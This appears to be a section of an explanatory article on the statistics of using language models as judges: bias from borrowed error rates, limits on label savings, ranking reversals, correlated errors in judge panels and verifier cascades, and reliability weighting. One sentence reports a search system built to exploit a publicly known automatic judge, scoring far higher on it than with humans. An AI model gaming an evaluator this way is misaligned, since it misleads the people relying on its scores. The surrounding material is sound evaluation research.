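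### Error rates borrowed from another model

The correction also fails if *t* and *f* were measured on a different model than the one under test. Zhou and colleagues found that the same verifier can accept 32% of a weak generator's wrong answers and 83% of a strong one's. The table shows the effect of measuring the judge's error rates on the weak model and using them for both models. In this example, the judge accepts 95% of right answers from either model.

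| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 40% | 80% |
| Share of answers accepted | 57% | 93% |
| Corrected with the weak model's error rates | 40% | 96% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 40% | 80% |

For the strong model, the borrowed correction is worse than none, since 96% is further from the truth than the raw 93%. It also widens the gap between the models from 40 points to 56. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that sharing one calibration set between models requires justification. It recommends reporting *t* − *f* for each model when comparing them, along with a confidence interval for the difference between those values.

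Measuring the error rates on the strong model removes this bias but gives a very imprecise result. If the developer labels 200 of the strong model's answers, about 40 will be wrong, and *t* − *f* is only 0.12. The corrected accuracy then has a standard error of about 15 points. Counting the right answers among the 200, without the judge, gives a standard error of 2.8 points.

### Why a weaker judge can't save more than half of the labels

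Prediction-powered inference is a better way to combine labels and verdicts. It takes the judge's acceptance rate on a large set of answers, then adds the average difference between label and verdict on a small labeled set. Suppose the judge accepts 93% of 10,000 answers. In a labeled sample of 200, it accepts 92% but only 80% are right, a difference of −12 points, so the estimate is 93 − 12 = 81%. If the labeled answers are a random sample of the same model's answers, this method is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. A refined version gives the verdicts less weight when they correlate weakly with the labels.

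Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, work out how much labeling this can save. Let *ρ* be the correlation between verdicts and labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, each label is worth at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels without a judge. They prove that no other unbiased method can beat this limit if it uses only the labels and verdicts and ignores what the questions say. They then show that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the labels at least half of the time but no more often than the model is right. The judge can therefore at best halve the number of labels needed.

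For example, say a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge misgrades ten of the answers. The judge agrees with the labels 90% of the time in every row of this table, but its usefulness depends on which answers it misgrades.

| The judge's ten mistakes | Answers it rejects | What 100 labels are worth with its help |
|---|---|---|
| All are right answers rejected | 20 | At most 180 labels |
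| Five right answers rejected, five wrong ones accepted | 10 | At most 125 labels |
| All are wrong answers accepted | 0 | 100 labels |

Even in the best case, half of the judge's rejections are mistakes, because the model makes so few errors. In the worst case, the judge accepts everything and provides no information. Judges tend to accept a strong model's errors, so using a judge may reduce the number of labels needed for strong models by far less than the limit. For the strong model in the earlier table, 100 labels with the judge's help are only about as useful as 103 labels without it.

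Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the judge's own answers served as the answer key. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 compared chat answers, and experts provided the true labels. The maximum saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama-3-70B, a weaker model to which the theorem doesn't apply. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a verdict increased the saving somewhat, to slightly above a factor of two when Llama-3.1-405B judged Llama-3-70B.

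These judges are from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model, not on how good either is. Its key assumption is that judging is about as hard as answering. When judging is much easier, a judge can make far fewer mistakes than the model, and the limit rises. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the limit is a factor of four. A good reference answer may make judging much easier than answering.

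### Accepting a little bias

The theorem covers only unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias in return for less random error. They estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. With few labels, the estimated error rates can be implausible, so the method keeps them within a range calculated from the labeled answers. The range narrows with more labels.

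A stratified version sorts the answers into groups by the judge's confidence, estimates the failure rate in each group, and averages the results. This helps because a judge's error rate usually varies with its confidence.

In one test, Llama-3.3-70B judged whether answers from Alpaca-7B were unsafe. Limiting the error rates reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with earlier methods, and the stratified version reduced it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. If the remaining error is mostly random, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. In a test on toxic comments, the reductions were up to 9% and 23%, respectively. In both tests the judge was a much larger model than the one it evaluated, so these results don't show how well the method works on models stronger than the judge.

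If the range allowed for the judge's error rate excludes the true rate, the estimate will be biased, and this bias can outweigh the benefit of restricting the range once there are many labels. When failures are rare, the rate at which the judge wrongly flags good answers matters most. Among 1,000 answers with 20 failures, an error of one percentage point in that rate changes the expected number of flagged answers by about ten, while the same error in the rate at which the judge catches failures changes it by only 0.2.

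### Ranking models without labels

People often use a benchmark only to find out which model is better. Ranking models is easier than estimating their accuracy, and sometimes requires no labels. If a judge has the same error rates for every model and accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, a more accurate model always has a higher acceptance rate. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that the ranking can still be recovered if judges treat their own answers differently from other models' answers, as long as there are at least two judges and four models.

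They also prove that this guarantee disappears when the scale has three or more levels, even with unlimited data. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 3:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored 1, 2 and 3 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 50%, 0%, 50% |
| True average if the judge makes no mistakes | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| True average if it scores half of the real 2s as 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

If the judge is harsh on middling answers, all of model A's 1s should have been 2s, and A is the better model. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the judge is harsh in this way. This could happen in practice, because judges often have the most trouble with partly correct work.

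Vossler and colleagues varied their assumptions about judge quality on five benchmarks to see whether the rankings changed. The rankings were stable on some, including GPQA's science questions and a set of summaries called SummEval, but not on the Omni-MATH competition problems.

Even with accept-or-reject verdicts, the guarantee requires a judge to have the same error rates on every model, and real judges don't. A judge that accepts more of a strong model's errors than a weak model's exaggerates the strong model's lead but leaves their order unchanged. The order is more likely to reverse when the models have similar accuracy. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 83% of its errors, while another is right 82% of the time and the judge accepts 50% of its errors. If the judge accepts 95% of right answers from both, the first model scores 93% and the second, more accurate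 model scores 87%.

A judge can reverse the ranking of the models it scores. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions graded against the judge's answers, and assume that every model is right whenever the judge is. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A model that corrects five of the judge's mistakes is right 85 times but scores 95, because each correction counts as an error. A model that corrects ten is right 90 times and scores 90. A perfect model gets the lowest score, 80. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when ten leading models were graded on MMLU against Llama-3-70B's answers, the ranking changed a great deal.

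A judge can have high overall agreement with human labels and still rank models wrongly. If it agrees with the labels 85% of the time for every model, its acceptance rate can still be up to 15 points too high for one model and 15 points too low for another. Without further information, the ranking is guaranteed only for models more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by two or three points, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement of about 99%.

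### Judging the best search systems

Search engines provide a direct test of how judges rank whole systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) compared 14 ways of ordering search results, using human relevance labels and several Gemini models as judges. Seven used a language model. Six others were artificial. One of these sorted the results by their human labels, and the other five added deliberate errors to that order. The table shows some of the scores from the 2019 test, where 1 is the best possible.

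| Ordering method | Score from human labels | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a trained language model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing pairs of results | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Sorted by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Sorted by human labels, then first and last swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

The judge correctly rated keyword search the weakest method but rated every language-model method above the human ordering. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relationship. Between the judge's ranking of all 14 methods and the human ranking, tau was only 0.08 in the 2019 test and 0.14 in the 2020 test. Among the six artificial methods, it was 0.60 in 2019 and 0.87 in 2020. The judge was therefore fairly good at comparing methods of the same kind but poor at comparing different kinds.

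The likely reason is that ordering search results and judging them are the same task, so a language-model ranker and a language-model judge make the same mistakes about relevance. Part of the reversal may also come from the human labels. Sorting by those labels puts overrated results near the top, as in the optimizer's curse, and the same labels are then used to grade the outcome.

Balog and colleagues also note that a judge can agree well with people across dozens of varied systems and still fail to identify the best ones. This is range restriction again, among systems instead of answers. They cite Clarke and Dietz, who found that automatic and human judgments of the top systems agreed weakly. One system designed to exploit a publicly known judge ranked 5th on automatic scores and 28th on human ones.

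### Asking the same judge again

The case for panels rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each judge is right more often than wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. If five independent judges were each right 80% of the time, their majority vote would be right 94% of the time.

The simplest panel is one judge asked several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. Qwen3 models made nearly the same errors each time they were asked, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. MiniMax models' errors were less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

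They explain these results with a model in which each question has its own chance of a correct verdict. These chances follow a beta distribution, which is more spread out when errors are more correlated. If the average accuracy is 80% and the correlation is 0.7, most questions are either almost always right or almost always wrong. Five votes then raise accuracy only to 80.7%, compared with 94% if errors were independent. On LLMBar, this model's predictions were typically within 0.8 points of the measured accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points.

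### Panels of different models

Using different models as judges reduces the correlation between their errors but leaves much of it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on four test sets. In three of them, the judges assessed how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and the true label was the majority view of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two answers.

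To measure independence, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. On the first test set, the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6.

| Test set | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge | Predicted for independent judges |
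|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions roughly account for differences in question difficulty by using separate error rates for three levels of human disagreement. When all nine judges gave the same verdict on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

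Panels are more useful than the comparison with the best judge suggests, because Kohli used the labels to identify that judge, and a developer without labels wouldn't know which one to choose. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel was about 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge.

People disagreed moderately or strongly on two-thirds of the sentence pairs, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings that the majority didn't choose. But this doesn't explain most of the correlation between the judges' errors. On the 179 MNLI pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

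Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

A judge with a different design can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests two models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Three language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident wrong verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Human raters disagreed on many of the items Jev got confidently wrong, so some of these errors may reflect uncertain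 labels.

Shared errors also limit cascades, in which a cheap judge decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a more expensive one. With the standard language models as the second stage, the best cascade was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the true labels to decide which cases to pass on. On most test sets, though, a cascade could match the best language-model judge for less than half the cost.

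### Requiring several checks

A developer can also return an answer only if it passes several checks in a row. Suppose 80% of a generator's errors are easy to catch and pass each check with a probability of 0.1, while the other 20% are hard to catch and pass with a probability of 0.95. On average, an error passes one check 27% of the time. If the checks were independent, 0.27³, or 2%, of the errors would pass three. The actual figure is

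0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 0.95³ = 17%.

| Number of checks | Errors that pass, if checks were independent | Errors that actually pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 7% | 19% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 12% |

The first check removes most of the easy errors. Hard errors, which the verifier can't recognize, make up 70% of those remaining by the second check and 96% by the third.

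Extra checks also reject right answers. Suppose 70% of the generator's answers are right and that right answers, like the hard errors, pass each check with a probability of 0.95. After one check, 89% of the accepted answers are right, and after three, 92%. More checks don't raise that share further, because the hard errors pass as often as right answers do. But the share of all answers that pass every check falls from 65% with three checks to 46% with ten.

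*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* generalizes this example. If *α* is the probability that a particular error passes one check, the share of errors that pass *k* checks is the average of *αᵏ* over all the generator's errors. If the checks were independent, the share would be (average *α*)ᵏ, which is never larger. In the paper's main example, half of the answers are right, errors pass a check 30% of the time on average, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times as many as if the checks were independent.

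If the verifier always accepts some type of error, no number of checks can raise precision to 100%. More checks can even lower precision if a larger share of wrong answers than of right answers passes almost every time. The first check may still help, but repeated checks eventually remove right answers faster than wrong ones.

A developer can detect the problem by running the verifier twice on a sample of the generator's known errors. If 27% pass one check and 19% pass both, as in the table, more checks with the same verifier will help little. Running a different verifier on the errors that the first one accepted shows whether the new verifier is worth adding.

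### Weighting judges by reliability

A simple vote gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. If judges' errors are independent and each judge is equally accurate whichever verdict is correct, the best weight for a judge with accuracy *a* is the logarithm of *a*/(1 − *a*). A judge that is right 90% of the time then has more than five times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time, so its verdict should stand even if five such judges disagree with it.

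Weighting judges by accuracy helps little when their accuracies are similar. Kohli's judges were right between 64% and 72% of the time on MNLI, and weighting them raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates reliability without labels gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI but lost 1.3 points on MNLI. Giving less weight to judges with correlated errors closed 21% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for judges with independent errors on RewardBench, but made the panel worse than a simple vote on AlphaNLI.

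Weighting has more to offer when some judges are much worse than others. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, combined eight small open models that compared pairs of summaries. In their model, the probability that judge *k* prefers summary *i* to summary *j* is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*)/*σₖ*)),

where *s* is a summary's quality and *σₖ* measures how noisy the judge is. If one summary is better by 1, a judge with *σ* = 0.5 prefers it with a probability of 88%, and a judge with *σ* = 2 with a probability of 62%. The method estimates all the qualities and noise levels together from the comparisons, without human labels. The table shows the average correlation with human rankings of the summaries of each article.

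| Method | Correlation with human rankings |
|---|---|
| Average the judges' preferences | 0.452 |
| Fit one consistent ranking, with equal weights | 0.494 |
| Fit one consistent ranking, weighted by reliability | 0.505 |
| Fit one consistent ranking from the best judge alone | 0.504 |

Most of the improvement came from fitting a consistent ranking, which resolves contradictory comparisons. Weighting added about 0.01. The weighted panel only matched Gemma-2-9B alone, but using it didn't require knowing that Gemma was the best judge.

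The estimated weights mostly reflected how consistent each judge's decisions were. This was useful because the more consistent judges also tended to agree better with people. But a judge that always prefers the longer summary is also perfectly consistent. Qian, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the judges share such a bias, no method without labels can distinguish them from accurate judges.
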